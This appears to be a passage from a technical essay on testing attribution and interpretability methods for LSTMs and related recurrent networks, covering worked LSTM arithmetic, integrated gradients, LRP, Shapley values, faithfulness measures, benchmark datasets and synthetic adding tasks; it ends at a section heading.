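# Evaluating Interpretability Methods for Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequential Data

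## Recurrent networks, the explanations made of them, and what it means to test one

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one step at a time and carries a state forward from each step to the next. The sequence may be a sentence, a recording of speech, a series of share prices or a patient's vital signs. Because the output depends on the state, an early word in a review can still affect the output after the last word. Training sets the weights, often many thousands of them, that determine how the state is updated and the output computed. Reading these weights reveals very little about why the network produced a particular output.

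Researchers have developed methods meant to explain why a recurrent network produces a given output. Some score the inputs, and others describe what the internal units do. These explanations are hard to test because the obvious check is to compare them with the true reason for the output, which is what they were supposed to provide.

### One LSTM unit, run by hand

Most of the tests concern the long short-term memory, or LSTM, a recurrent network that Hochreiter and Schmidhuber proposed in 1997. It keeps two vectors, a cell state $c_t$ and a hidden state $h_t$, which both start at zero. Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, write the update for an input $x_t$ in its most common form:

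$$i_t = \sigma(W_i h_{t-1} + U_i x_t + b_i)$$
$$f_t = \sigma(W_f h_{t-1} + U_f x_t + b_f)$$
$$o_t = \sigma(W_o h_{t-1} + U_o x_t + b_o)$$
$$g_t = \tanh(W_g h_{t-1} + U_g x_t + b_g)$$
$$c_t = i_t \odot g_t + f_t \odot c_{t-1}$$
$$h_t = \tanh(c_t) \odot o_t$$

The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, tanh maps it into the range from −1 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The cell state is the network's memory. At each step the network computes a candidate $g_t$ to store, and the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of it enters the cell. The forget gate $f_t$ is misleadingly named, since the cell keeps all of its previous contents when the gate's value is 1. The output gate $o_t$ controls how much of the cell state passes into the hidden state, which the next step's gates and the output layer receive. After the last step, a linear layer turns the hidden state into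 class scores or, in a regression task, a predicted number.

In this example, a single unit has input gate $\sigma(2x_t)$, a forget gate fixed at $\sigma(2) = 0.881$, an output gate fixed at 0.5, and candidate $\tanh(x_t + 0.5h_{t-1})$. Its input is the sequence 1, −1.

At the first step the input gate is 0.881 and the candidate is tanh(1) = 0.762, so the cell becomes 0.881 × 0.762 = 0.671 and the hidden state 0.5 × tanh(0.671) = 0.293. At the second step the input gate drops to σ(−2) = 0.119 and the candidate is tanh(−1 + 0.146) = −0.693. The cell keeps 0.881 × 0.671 = 0.591 from the first step, adds 0.119 × (−0.693) = −0.083, and ends at 0.508. The hidden state, which is the output here, is 0.234.

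The second input is as large as the first and has the opposite sign, but it barely changes the memory because it also closes the input gate. If the gate had been as open as at the first step, the cell would have ended near −0.02. In a full LSTM, the gates also depend on the previous hidden state, so the effect of one input can depend on every input before it.

The same experiments also use two relatives of the LSTM, the simple recurrent network and the gated recurrent unit (GRU). *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling* (Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2014) describes how the three differ. A simple recurrent network has no gates and overwrites its state at every step with a squashed sum of the new input and the old state. In training, its gradients tend to fade over long sequences. A GRU blends the old state with a candidate state, using an update gate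 to set the proportions. It has no separate memory cell or output gate, so it exposes its whole state.

### Three things that go by the name of interpretation

The most common kind of interpretation gives each input a score, called its relevance, for a single prediction. A heatmap is a picture of these scores. A second kind assigns roles to internal units. *Beyond Word Importance* (Murdoch, Liu and Yu, 2018) describes how Karpathy and colleagues found entries of an LSTM's cell state that tracked readable properties of a text, such as whether the current character was inside quotation marks. Most entries could not be interpreted this way, and it remained unclear how the interpretable ones combined into a prediction. A third kind describes the whole computation, for instance "the cell adds one for every *a*, subtracts one for every *b*, and the output is *true* if the total is above zero".

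*Sequential Interpretability*, a survey by Shickel and Rashidi (2020), similarly distinguishes techniques that address how a network makes its prediction from those that address why it made a particular one. The difference affects how an explanation can be tested. The sentence about counting implies an output for every possible string, so one string can refute it. A claim that unit 12 tracks quotation marks can be checked by training a probe (a simple model that reads a chosen quantity from the network's state) or by switching the unit off (an ablation). A heatmap is a row of numbers about one input. It doesn't predict the network's output on every string or what a particular unit tracks, and what would make its numbers right depends a good deal on how the method defines them.

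### How attribution methods arrive at their scores

In this section, $f(x)$ is the output being explained, $T$ is the length of the sequence, and $R_i$ is the relevance of input $i$. When the inputs are words, each is represented as a vector, and a word's relevance is usually the sum of the relevances of its vector's entries.

The simplest procedure takes the gradient. Arras and colleagues square it, $R_i = (\partial f/\partial x_i)^2$, which discards the sign, so evidence for a class looks the same as evidence against it. Gradient×Input keeps the sign and multiplies the gradient by the input, $R_i = x_i \cdot \partial f/\partial x_i$. For a linear function, this is exactly the term the input adds to the sum. Both methods need one forward and one backward pass through the network, about $2T$ steps.

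Gradients fail where the function is flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$. Between $x = 0$ and $x = 2$ the output climbs from 0 to 1, but at $x = 2$ the curve has levelled off, the gradient is zero, and so is the relevance of the only input there is. Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline input $x'$, a neutral value that stands for absence:

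$$R_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, the average gradient is one half and the distance is 2, so the relevance is 1, which is the correct value. The scores always add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. The method needs 20 to 300 gradient computations and a baseline, which is harder to choose than it sounds. To get reasonable scores on review texts, Murdoch and colleagues needed extended experiments and correspondence with the method's inventors. They settled on rows of full stops as the baseline, and numerical problems still spoiled the scores for roughly 6% of their sample of Yelp reviews.

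Occlusion replaces one input with the baseline and records the change in the output, $R_i = f(x) - f(x_{|x_i=0})$, without using derivatives. For a classifier, one can use the class probability instead of the raw score. Each input needs its own forward pass, so the computation grows with $T^2$.

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts from the output value and hands it backwards, layer by layer, until it reaches the inputs. Where a unit $j$ computes a weighted sum $z_j$ of the values $z_i$ below it, each of those receives a share in proportion to its term:

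$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j$$

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. Total relevance stays the same as it is passed back through the network, except for what ε and the biases absorb. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues, 2019) compares this to the conservation of electric charge. LRP needs only one forward and one backward pass. The product of a gate and a signal needs a separate rule because it is not a weighted sum, and published versions of LRP differ on that rule.

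Contextual decomposition is specific to LSTMs. Murdoch and colleagues pick a word or phrase and split the state at every step into $h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t$, where $\beta_t$ holds what comes from the phrase alone and $\gamma_t$ holds the rest, including every interaction between the phrase and its surroundings. To do this they rewrite each gate as a sum of contributions, multiply out the products in the cell update, and sort the resulting terms into the two parts. The relevance of the phrase is then $w \cdot \beta_T$, with $w$ the weights of the output layer. The delicate step is the rewriting, because tanh of a sum is not a sum of tanhs. They average over the orders in which the terms could arrive. With two terms, the first one gets

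$$L(y_1) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big([\tanh(y_1) - \tanh(0)] + [\tanh(y_1 + y_2) - \tanh(y_2)]\big)$$

The two parts add up to the true state, but that doesn't guarantee that the split is correct. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) treats the split as an approximation, because words interact nonlinearly and no sum can isolate the effect of one word exactly. Scoring every word takes $T$ forward passes, so the total computation again grows with $T^2$.

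The same averaging over orders, applied to the inputs themselves, gives the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players. Put the inputs in some order, switch them on one by one, note how much the output moves when input $i$ arrives, and average over all orders:

$$R_i = \frac{1}{T!}\sum_{\text{orders}} \big[f(\text{earlier inputs and } i) - f(\text{earlier inputs})\big]$$

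According to *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022), computing the exact value takes an exponential number of evaluations, so in practice people sample random orders of the inputs. *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* (Mitchell, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) points out that one order takes $T + 1$ evaluations and gives an estimate for every input. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of orders. For a sequence of 256 inputs, a hundred orders take 25,700 evaluations.

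The two-step unit above is small enough to work out most of these scores by hand. Its output is 0.234, and a baseline of two zeros gives 0. The LRP row uses a rule that assigns no relevance to gates.

| Method | Relevance of the first input (1) | Relevance of the second input (−1) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×Input | 0.184 | 0.033 | 0.217 |
| Occlusion | 0.280 | −0.056 | 0.223 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.296 | −0.062 | 0.234 |
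| LRP | 0.279 | −0.045 | 0.234 |
| Shapley value | 0.285 | −0.051 | 0.234 |

All five rank the first input far ahead, but they disagree about the sign of the second, even though the arithmetic is correct in each. Some scores are negative because the −1 lowers the output compared with a zero in its place. Gradient×Input gives a positive score because it measures the effect of a small change, whereas occlusion measures the effect of removal. At −1, lowering the input slightly shuts the gate a little more and *raises* the output, so the slope is negative, and multiplying it by the negative input gives a positive number. Here anyone can trace the disagreement to the gate. In a trained LSTM with hundreds of units, a positive score where other methods give negative ones would just look like an error, and nobody could tell which method was wrong.

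### Faithful or merely convincing

An explanation can be judged on its plausibility, which is how well it matches what people expect, and on its faithfulness, which is how well it matches what the network computes. The two are largely independent. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that much published work conflates them, and that the worst case is a plausible but unfaithful explanation, for example one given to a judge who consults a model's forecast of reoffending.

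They make the point with an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking heatmaps and would make better decisions with the system than without it. The system would therefore succeed in a user study, even though its highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached any answer.

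Jacovi and Goldberg draw two rules from this. First, people should not judge an explanation's faithfulness by looking at it, since anyone who could tell whether a heatmap matched the network would not need the heatmap. Second, a test of faithfulness should not rely on human-provided correct answers, because a wrong prediction needs a faithful explanation as much as a right one, and because correct answers reflect an idea of what the model *should* do.

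They also list, without endorsing them, three assumptions that existing tests rely on. The first is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning. This is doubtful for recurrent networks, because Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, solved the same task perfectly with two different LSTMs, one that keeps counters and one that steps through the states of an automaton. A faithful account of their internal units must differ between the two. The assumption is easier to defend for the relevance of inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues even require as an axiom that networks with identical outputs get identical attributions, and LRP violates this axiom.

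The second assumption is that similar inputs with similar outputs involve similar reasoning. The third is that some inputs matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. Every heatmap relies on something like this third assumption, and even the two-step unit violates it slightly. The first input alone yields 0.290 and the second alone yields −0.045, but together they yield 0.234 rather than their sum, 0.245. Since any explanation simpler than the network loses something, Jacovi and Goldberg expect that a determined critic will always find a counterexample. They call for measuring degrees of faithfulness for a given model, task or region of inputs, instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict. That seems right, and it also means that a single failed case is weaker evidence than the person presenting it may want.

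### Whose fault is an odd heatmap?

In a negative restaurant review containing the phrase "used to be my favorite", Murdoch and colleagues found that four earlier methods scored "favorite" as neutral or negative, while their own method, contextual decomposition, scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative. They count this as a success. Their evidence that "favorite" should be positive is its weight in a separate logistic regression, which is in the 93rd percentile. Arras and colleagues object that a linear model ignores context, which an LSTM can use. The LSTM might well treat "favorite" after "used to be" as negative evidence, in which case the four older heatmaps would be the faithful ones.

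For any network, a heatmap can look wrong because the method misrepresents a network that works properly, or because it accurately represents a network that works in a strange way. Sundararajan and colleagues add that the test itself may be at fault. If an experimenter blanks out part of the input and the score drops, the cause may be that the blanked part mattered or that the training data contained no such inputs. They turned to axioms because every empirical test they could think of failed to separate these causes.

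Axioms rule out some bad methods, but they do not determine which of the remaining methods is best. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients assigns the whole output to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller input all along the path. The Shapley value assigns half the output to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that the choice between the two is "somewhat subjective". *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that methods that satisfy completeness by construction pass a test of it trivially, so the test cannot distinguish between them.

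### What the experimenter knows beforehand

The way out is to arrange matters so that some of the answer is available before any method runs. Experiments differ in how much.

Hand-built networks, in which a person sets every weight, are at the top. Hao built LSTMs this way to rule out the network as the source of a discrepancy. If the heatmap contradicts the known computation, either the method is wrong or the expectation about what relevance should look like is wrong. The two-step unit shows that the second possibility remains. Hand-built networks are also less realistic, since training might never produce such weights.

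One level down, the network is trained, but the experimenter knows the rule of the task. Arras and colleagues trained LSTMs to add or subtract two numbers hidden in a sequence, and kept only networks with very small errors. The rule determines how much each number should contribute, so the experimenter can check the size and sign of the relevance assigned to it.

A weaker test relies on knowing only the position of the decisive input. Arras and colleagues describe an experiment by Yang and colleagues, who trained an LSTM to detect whether a sequence of handwritten digits contained a zero, and then checked that high relevance fell on the zeros. It is not known in this case how much relevance the zeros should get, or how much their neighbours may get.

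In both of these cases the heatmap is meant to explain a trained network, and we can know a task's rule without knowing how the network solves the task. Suppose the task is to say whether a string contains an *a* with a *b* somewhere after it, and the string is *aab*. By the rule, both *a*'s form a valid pair with the *b*. One network could count both *a*'s, while another could set a flag at the first and ignore the second. Both networks would be right on every string, but a heatmap faithful to one would be unfaithful to the other. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) distinguish the features that produce the label in the data from the features that influence the model's prediction, and hold that explanations should be judged against the latter.

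Their solution is to generate artificial data from separable components, remove one component cleanly, and take the change in the model's output as that component's true importance. The ground truth then depends on the model as well as the data. But the formula is the same as occlusion's, applied to whole components, so the benchmark presumably favours methods that work in a similar way. High accuracy on fresh data also helps to rule out networks that follow a quite different rule, though it cannot distinguish the counter from the flag.

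With real data, the experimenter usually has only the network's output to test an explanation against. In a deletion test, the experimenter removes the inputs that a method ranks highest and measures how far the output falls. For an LSTM trained on film reviews or river levels, there may be no better option. What counts as a good result then depends partly on the choice of measure. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) compare three accepted measures in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's score when the selected inputs are deleted, and should be large. Sufficiency is the drop when only the selected inputs remain, and should be small. Infidelity is the squared gap between the change that the relevances predict and the change that occurs, averaged over random perturbations. Shanklin et al. prove that any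 two of these measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order.

Measures of faithfulness can give conflicting scores. If a review contains both "superb" and "excellent", and either word alone would produce the same verdict, an explanation consisting only of "superb" has perfect sufficiency but no comprehensiveness. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is a single requirement, but that several of its details depend on the purpose of the explanation. In this example, the explanation should score highly if the purpose is to find words that would have been enough for the verdict, but not if it is to find the words the verdict depended on.

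## Which sequences and tasks are used, and how classification and regression differ as tests

Some sequences and tasks make a test of a heatmap almost impossible to fail. For example, if an LSTM classifies film reviews as positive or negative and a method highlights "dreadful" in a negative one, the heatmap looks right, but it would look equally right for a model that only counts words and has no memory.

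### What a dataset has to offer

A good test task has answers that depend on the order of the inputs, which a recurrent network can use but a model that only counts words can't. An experimenter can check this by shuffling the steps and seeing whether the correct answer changes. Some well-known tasks fail this check, including the adding problem, on which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber tested the LSTM in 1997. In that problem, each step has a number and a marker, and the target is the sum of the two marked numbers. Shuffling the steps doesn't change the sum, so the task tests memory over long gaps but not order. If the target is instead the earlier marked number minus the later one, the task tests both.

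The experimenter must also know which positions matter, or at least be able to alter positions and observe the output. Altering them is difficult because, for example, a flat stretch in the middle of a heartbeat makes the signal unusual. Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GRAIL*, scored their explanation method twice on each dataset. When they filled the removed regions with realistic generated signal, the method scored 0.872 on synthetic series and 0.828 on electrocardiograms. When they used a neutral filler that does not resemble real data, it scored −0.184 and 0.374. The method itself uses generated signal in place of removed regions, so the higher scores come from the kind of removal that suits it.

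The network also has to solve the task on sequences it wasn't trained on, and accuracy alone can be a misleading measure of whether it does. If one patient in ten dies, a model that predicts survival for everyone is right 90% of the time without having learned anything from the records.

Finally, a simpler model should do worse on the task than the LSTM. A linear classifier or a forecast that repeats the last value takes minutes to try. If it does as well as the LSTM, the experimenter has no evidence that the LSTM computes anything more complicated, and a good score for the interpretability method may only mean that the method can explain a simple function.

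### The usual choices

The table compares the main datasets. An input channel is one of the values that arrive at each step, such as heart rate or rainfall.

| Dataset | Length | Input channels | Output | What experimenters know about the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding problem | Free choice, from a few steps to hundreds | 2 (number and marker) | A number | The two relevant positions, and the size and sign of each contribution |
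| Formal languages | Free choice | 1 symbol per step | Accept or reject, or the next symbol | The full rule, but not how a trained network applies it |
| Sequential MNIST | 784 pixels | 1 (brightness) | One of ten digits | The label, and which pixels contain ink |
| Sentiment sentences | About 20 words on average | 1 word per step, as a vector | Two or five classes | People's ratings of sentences and phrases |
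| Intensive-care records | Often 48 hours | About 30 measurements | Probability of death | Whether the patient died, but no positions |
| Planted-signal series | Free choice | One or several | Usually a class | The positions of the signal |
| Forecasting sets | A chosen window, up to several hundred steps | Often 7 to 21 | A number for each future step | The values that followed, but no positions |
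| Streamflow | Often 365 days | About 5 weather variables | River flow on one day | General hydrology, such as when snow melts |

Electrocardiograms fall between planted signals and ordinary real data, because cardiologists have marked the waves of each beat. In *TimeSAE*, Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) explain a network that detects irregular rhythms, and treat the QRS interval, the sharp spike of the heartbeat, as the correct explanation. But the markings record what a cardiologist would look at, so if the network had learned to use the shape of the wave after the spike, a faithful heatmap would score lower.

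The same paper reports a score for agreement with the right answer on ETTh1, a set of hourly readings from an electricity transformer. It is hard to say what this score measures, because no one has established which hours matter. The score is 0.741, the same as the paper's score for FreqShapes, a dataset with planted signals whose relevant positions are known exactly.

### Blank pixels, yesterday's price and slow vital signs

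Sequential MNIST feeds a handwritten digit to the network one pixel at a time, row by row. Each digit fits in a 20 × 20 pixel box inside a 28 × 28 image, so at least 384 of the 784 steps are background. This is a reasonable test of memory because the network must typically retain information about the digit for about a hundred blank steps after the last stroke.

Sequential MNIST is much weaker as a test of heatmaps. If the background and the baseline are both zero, occlusion, Gradient×Input and integrated gradients give every background pixel a relevance of exactly zero, whatever the network computes. They therefore beat a random ranking just by avoiding the background, and ranking pixels by brightness would be a fairer comparison. These methods also can't assign relevance to missing ink, even though the lack of ink on the left is what distinguishes a 3 from an 8. A linear classifier that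 receives all the pixels at once gets about nine in ten digits right, so much of the task needs no memory.

A forecast of a price series can look accurate just by repeating the last value. If a share index stands near 5,000 and moves by 40 points on a typical day, repeating yesterday's close gives an error of 0.8%, which looks excellent on a chart. An LSTM trained to predict the price may therefore learn little more than to copy its last input. A faithful heatmap would then put almost all the relevance on the last step, but so would any method that happens to favour recent steps, so the test can't separate the two. *Response Characterization for Auditing Cell Dynamics in Long Short-term Memory Networks* (Hasani, Amini and colleagues, 2018) studied single cells on two classification and two regression sets. The regression sets were the S&P 500 index and the Mauna Loa carbon dioxide record,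 which is also easy to predict without an LSTM because it rises steadily and repeats a yearly cycle. Predicting the daily change in a price instead of its level removes the easy solution, but it may leave very little for any network to learn.

Vital signs in intensive-care records change slowly, so neighbouring hours carry much the same information. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) compares methods on a model that predicts mortality from MIMIC-III, a public collection of hospital records. Deleting the top 20% of inputs gave a comprehensiveness of 0.141 for the paper's own method, 0.079 for integrated gradients and 0.002 for a random selection. Sufficiency tests the model on only the selected inputs, and a lower score is better. The random selection did best, with 0.027 against 0.053 for the paper's method and 0.088 for integrated gradients.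 A random fifth of the record is spread over the whole stay, which is presumably why the model loses so little. Sufficiency is therefore a much less informative test than comprehensiveness on data like these.

In an example from *Beyond Sufficiency* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026), three methods each selected half of one recording from an epilepsy dataset, and each half was enough to preserve the model's prediction. Deleting each half separately lowered the model's confidence by 0.001, 0.514 and 0.740. The selection that produced the 0.001 drop was therefore sufficient for the prediction but almost entirely unnecessary.

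### Logits, probabilities and a word that changes nothing

In a classification task the experimenter has to decide which number to explain. A classifier with several classes first computes a raw score for each, the logit $z_c$, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$y_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_i e^{z_i}}$$

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If adding a word to the sentence raises all three logits by 1, to 3, 2 and 1, every term in the softmax fraction is multiplied by $e$. This factor cancels, so the probabilities don't change. Occlusion therefore gives the word a relevance of 1, a third of the logit's value, when it is used to explain the first logit, but a relevance of zero when it is used to explain the corresponding probability.

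The same happens with gradients, as Lerma and Lucas showed in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023). When an input raises every logit at the same rate $K$, each logit's gradient is $K$, which can be any number, while each probability's gradient is $y_c(1-1)K = 0$. Two training runs could therefore produce networks with identical probabilities but very different logit heatmaps.

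This can also be done deliberately. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) describes how to alter an image classifier by adding the same term, which depends on one corner of an internal layer, to every logit. The logits then depend strongly on that corner, but the probabilities do not change. The algebra holds for any network that ends in a softmax, including an LSTM. According to *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020), one can reshape the gradients of the logits arbitrarily without affecting the training loss. The paper suggests that these gradients still tend to look meaningful in trained networks because the logits implicitly model what inputs of each class look like, and the gradients reflect how well that model matches the real data. These arguments show that the problem is possible in principle,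 but not how often ordinary training produces it.

Explaining the probability has a drawback too, because it can make a word that contributed a lot look irrelevant. With logits of 10, 0 and 0, the probability of the first class is 0.9999, and deleting a word that contributed 2 of the 10 lowers it only to 0.9993. For this reason, Lerma and Lucas, who generally recommend probabilities, make an exception for methods that work poorly when gradients vanish. They point out that integrated gradients has to use probabilities to keep its guarantee that networks with identical outputs get identical attributions.

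Comparing two classes by the difference between their logits avoids both problems. The difference is unaffected by the word that raises all the logits together, and it changes by 2 in the confident example. A two-class network with a single logit already has this advantage, since its logit is the log-odds.

### Regression fixes the size as well as the sign

A test on a classifier can usually check the order and sign of relevances but not their size, because multiplying all the logits by ten leaves every decision the same. In regression, the target fixes the scale. If a network has learned to add two marked numbers, and they are 0.6 and −0.4, its output is 0.2. With a baseline of zeros, the relevances of those two numbers should be 0.6 and −0.4, and all others should be zero. A network trained only to detect whether the sum is positive could correctly produce a logit of either 2 or 20 for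 the same sequence.

Regression also constrains the network more. A classifier only has to get the sign of the sum right, so its output can stay flat except where the sign changes, while a regression network with small errors has to follow the sum over its whole range. This narrows down what a faithful heatmap can look like, and is a good reason to prefer regression when the experimenter controls the task. The experimenter still has to check each relevance separately as well as their total, because relevances of 0.1 and 0.1 add up to an output of 0.2 even when the inputs were not 0.1 and 0.1.

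Before training on real data, researchers usually rescale inputs and targets to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. If a river's flow has a standard deviation of 3 millimetres a day, a relevance of 0.5 then corresponds to 1.5 millimetres a day. A baseline of zeros represents average weather rather than zero rainfall, so the rainfall input on a dry day can receive negative relevance. A hydrologist who expected zero relevance might wrongly blame the method for this effect of the baseline.

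### Forecasts need scores for every future step

A forecasting network often predicts many steps ahead, and a past value can affect each prediction differently. If yesterday's reading raises the forecast for tomorrow by 3 and lowers the forecast for the day after by 3, a heatmap for the sum of the two forecasts gives that reading a score of zero. Li, Ravikiran and Gautam (2026), in *NVExplain*, therefore score past steps separately for each future step. They explain MOMENT, a model that predicts 72 steps from a window of 512. Scoring the latest 128 past steps, or lags, for each predicted step produces 9,216 scores for a single series.

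Many recurrent forecasters predict later steps by using their own earlier forecasts as inputs. The experimenter then has to decide whether to treat such a forecast as an input in its own right or to pass its relevance back to the past data it was computed from.

To test their scores, Li and colleagues remove the top-ranked lags by replacing them with the dataset's mean. A future step passes if its forecast changes by a minimum relative amount and by clearly more than it does after control removals. Integrated gradients passed for 83.8% of future steps on both ETTh1 and exchange rates, 76.1% on influenza cases and 48.5% on weather. Random scores passed for 7.4% to 17.3%. The relative threshold is easier to meet when a forecast is near zero, as many are on rescaled data. An increase of 0.01 is a 50% change from 0.02 but a 0.5% change from 2.00.

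The paper's own method reached 99.1%, 88.9%, 67.1% and 96.3% on the same four sets. It measures how far the network's internal representation moves as the window slides forward, weights each movement by its age, and keeps a running total across lags. No term is negative, so the total can't fall. The published formula therefore ranks the lags by age alone, in the same order for every input and every future step. If the code follows the formula, a fixed ordering by age outscored integrated gradients on three of the four datasets. Beating random scores is evidently too easy, so forecasting tests should include such an ordering as a baseline.

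### Accuracy, output or error

After removing inputs, an experimenter can measure the effect as a loss of accuracy, a change in the output or a rise in the error. Accuracy is the crudest measure because it changes only when the predicted class does. With two classes, a fall in the predicted class's probability from 0.95 to 0.55 has no effect on accuracy, but a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 does. Jang, Kim and Yang (2025) object in *TIMING* that accuracy also depends on the true labels, which shifts the test from the model to the data. If the network relies on a misleading pattern, removing that pattern can raise the accuracy, so a heatmap that correctly identified it scores badly.

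The change in the output needs no labels, but removing several inputs at once can hide their effects. Suppose four inputs contribute 0.3, −0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 to a probability and do not interact. Removing the two largest changes the output by nothing, and removing the two smallest changes it by 0.2, so the wrong ranking wins. Jang and colleagues instead remove inputs one at a time and add up the changes along the way. With $x_k$ for the input after $k$ removals, their measure is

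$$\mathrm{CPD} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \lVert f(x_k) - f(x_{k+1}) \rVert_1$$

where CPD stands for cumulative prediction difference. Counting one class only, the two largest inputs now score 0.6 and the two smallest 0.2.

The choice of measure can reverse a result. On mortality prediction with MIMIC-III, Jang and colleagues used integrated gradients to rank inputs by signed relevance and by absolute relevance. After masking a tenth of the inputs, 85.5% of predictions stayed the same under the signed ranking and 97.4% under the absolute one, which makes the signed ranking look far better. On CPD, however, the absolute ranking did better, scoring 0.342 against 0.248. Jang and colleagues also warn that alternating between positive and negative inputs can inflate CPD.

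A result from Oublal and colleagues shows why it's worth checking a measure on a model simple enough to have a known answer. They explain DLinear, which in its standard form is a linear function of its inputs, so integrated gradients assigns each input exactly the term it adds. Yet integrated gradients came last of eleven methods on their measure, the squared change in output after removal, scoring 0.91 against 1.89 for the best, perhaps partly because terms of opposite sign cancel when removed together. Their own method, which scored 1.86, also removes learned components of a series instead of single inputs, so the scores aren't directly comparable.

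In regression, people often measure how much the error rises when an input is removed, but an important input can look harmful by chance. Suppose the true value is 10 and the network predicts 12. Removing one input lowers the prediction by 3, to 9, and reduces the error from 2 to 1. Removing another raises the prediction by only 1, to 13, but increases the error to 3. Judged by error, the second input seems important and the first seems harmful.

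Averaging over many sequences helps, under one condition. Write $e$ for the original error, prediction minus truth, and $r$ for the amount by which the prediction falls when the input goes. The new error is $e - r$, so the squared error changes by

$$(e - r)^2 - e^2 = r^2 - 2er$$

For the two inputs above, this gives 9 − 12 = −3 and 1 + 4 = 5. If $e$ and $r$ are unrelated and the errors average zero, the term $2er$ averages to zero over many sequences, and the mean rise in squared error equals the mean of $r^2$, the squared change in output. If the network overreacts to an input, $e$ and $r$ tend to have the same sign, and removing the input can reduce the error even on average. Knowing this is useful for improving the network, but the change in output is better for testing an explanation of what the network computes.

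### More transformers, fewer recurrent networks

Many recent tests of explanations for sequences use transformers instead of recurrent networks. Transformers process all the steps together and link them through attention weights, rather than carrying a state forward. In their main experiments, Ma and colleagues use a standard transformer on three datasets with planted signals and three real ones. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* covers two transformers for hospital records, BAT and STraTS. Li and colleagues explain the transformer MOMENT, and the main models in Oublal and colleagues are also transformers, except for DLinear. Menadjiev and colleagues explain convolutional networks and score between 20 and 100 sequences per dataset.

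*A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (2026) includes recurrent networks in its comparison of methods on hospital records from MIMIC-IV. Of these six papers from 2026, four mainly explain transformers and one explains recurrent networks. Six papers are too few to estimate a share for the whole field, but they contrast noticeably with the survey by Shickel and Rashidi, whose examples from 2020 include recurrent networks that process text character by character and others that process drivers' GPS traces.

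Bento and colleagues presented TimeSHAP in 2021 to explain recurrent models, and Li and colleagues now run it on a transformer. A good score on a transformer does not carry over to an LSTM. In a transformer, attention can connect an early step directly to the output layer's input, whereas in an LSTM the first input reaches the output only through the gates of every later step. A method that mishandles products of gates and signals, or loses early inputs as gradients fade, could therefore pass every test on a transformer.

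There is still a practical reason to study recurrent networks. *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* reports that the full transformer predicted worse than its rivals on the clinical tasks. StageNet, a recurrent model, predicted as well with added attention layers as without them. Those layers allow an attribution method based on attention weights and their gradients, which ran about 15 times faster than integrated gradients and was about as faithful. For models without attention, the paper still favours integrated gradients, even though it is slower. The StageNet with attention could suit a hospital that needs explanations quickly, but it may reach its predictions differently from the original StageNet despite being equally accurate, so its heatmaps can't be used to explain the original.

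## Trained LSTMs on sums and differences

To check the size and sign of relevances, Arras and colleagues trained the smallest possible LSTMs to add and subtract two numbers. Each step of the input has two entries, one of which is always zero. At two random steps, $a$ and $b$, the number is in the first row. At all other steps it is in the second row and has no effect on the target:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & n_a & 0 & 0 & n_b & 0 \\ n_1 & n_2 & 0 & n_4 & n_5 & 0 & n_7 \end{pmatrix}$$

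The target is $n_a + n_b$ in one task and $n_a - n_b$ in the other. The original adding problem uses markers to indicate which numbers are relevant, but it is unclear how much relevance the markers themselves should get. Here a number's row replaces the marker, so every irrelevant step should get zero relevance.

The LSTM has one hidden unit and a linear output without a bias, for a total of 17 weights. Arras and colleagues trained it on 10,000 sequences of 4 to 10 steps and tested it on 2,500 sequences of 13 or 14 steps. For each task they collected 50 networks with a mean squared error below $10^{-4}$, or a typical error of about 0.01. Around half of the training runs for addition and a third of those for subtraction met this threshold. Discarding the others makes sense, because the correct relevances are unknown for a network that can't do the task.

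Subtraction is harder because the network's single cell has to store both the first number and the fact that it has arrived. The numbers used for subtraction all lie between 0.5 and 1, while those for addition can also lie between −1 and −0.5.

### What 0.8 and 0.5 should get

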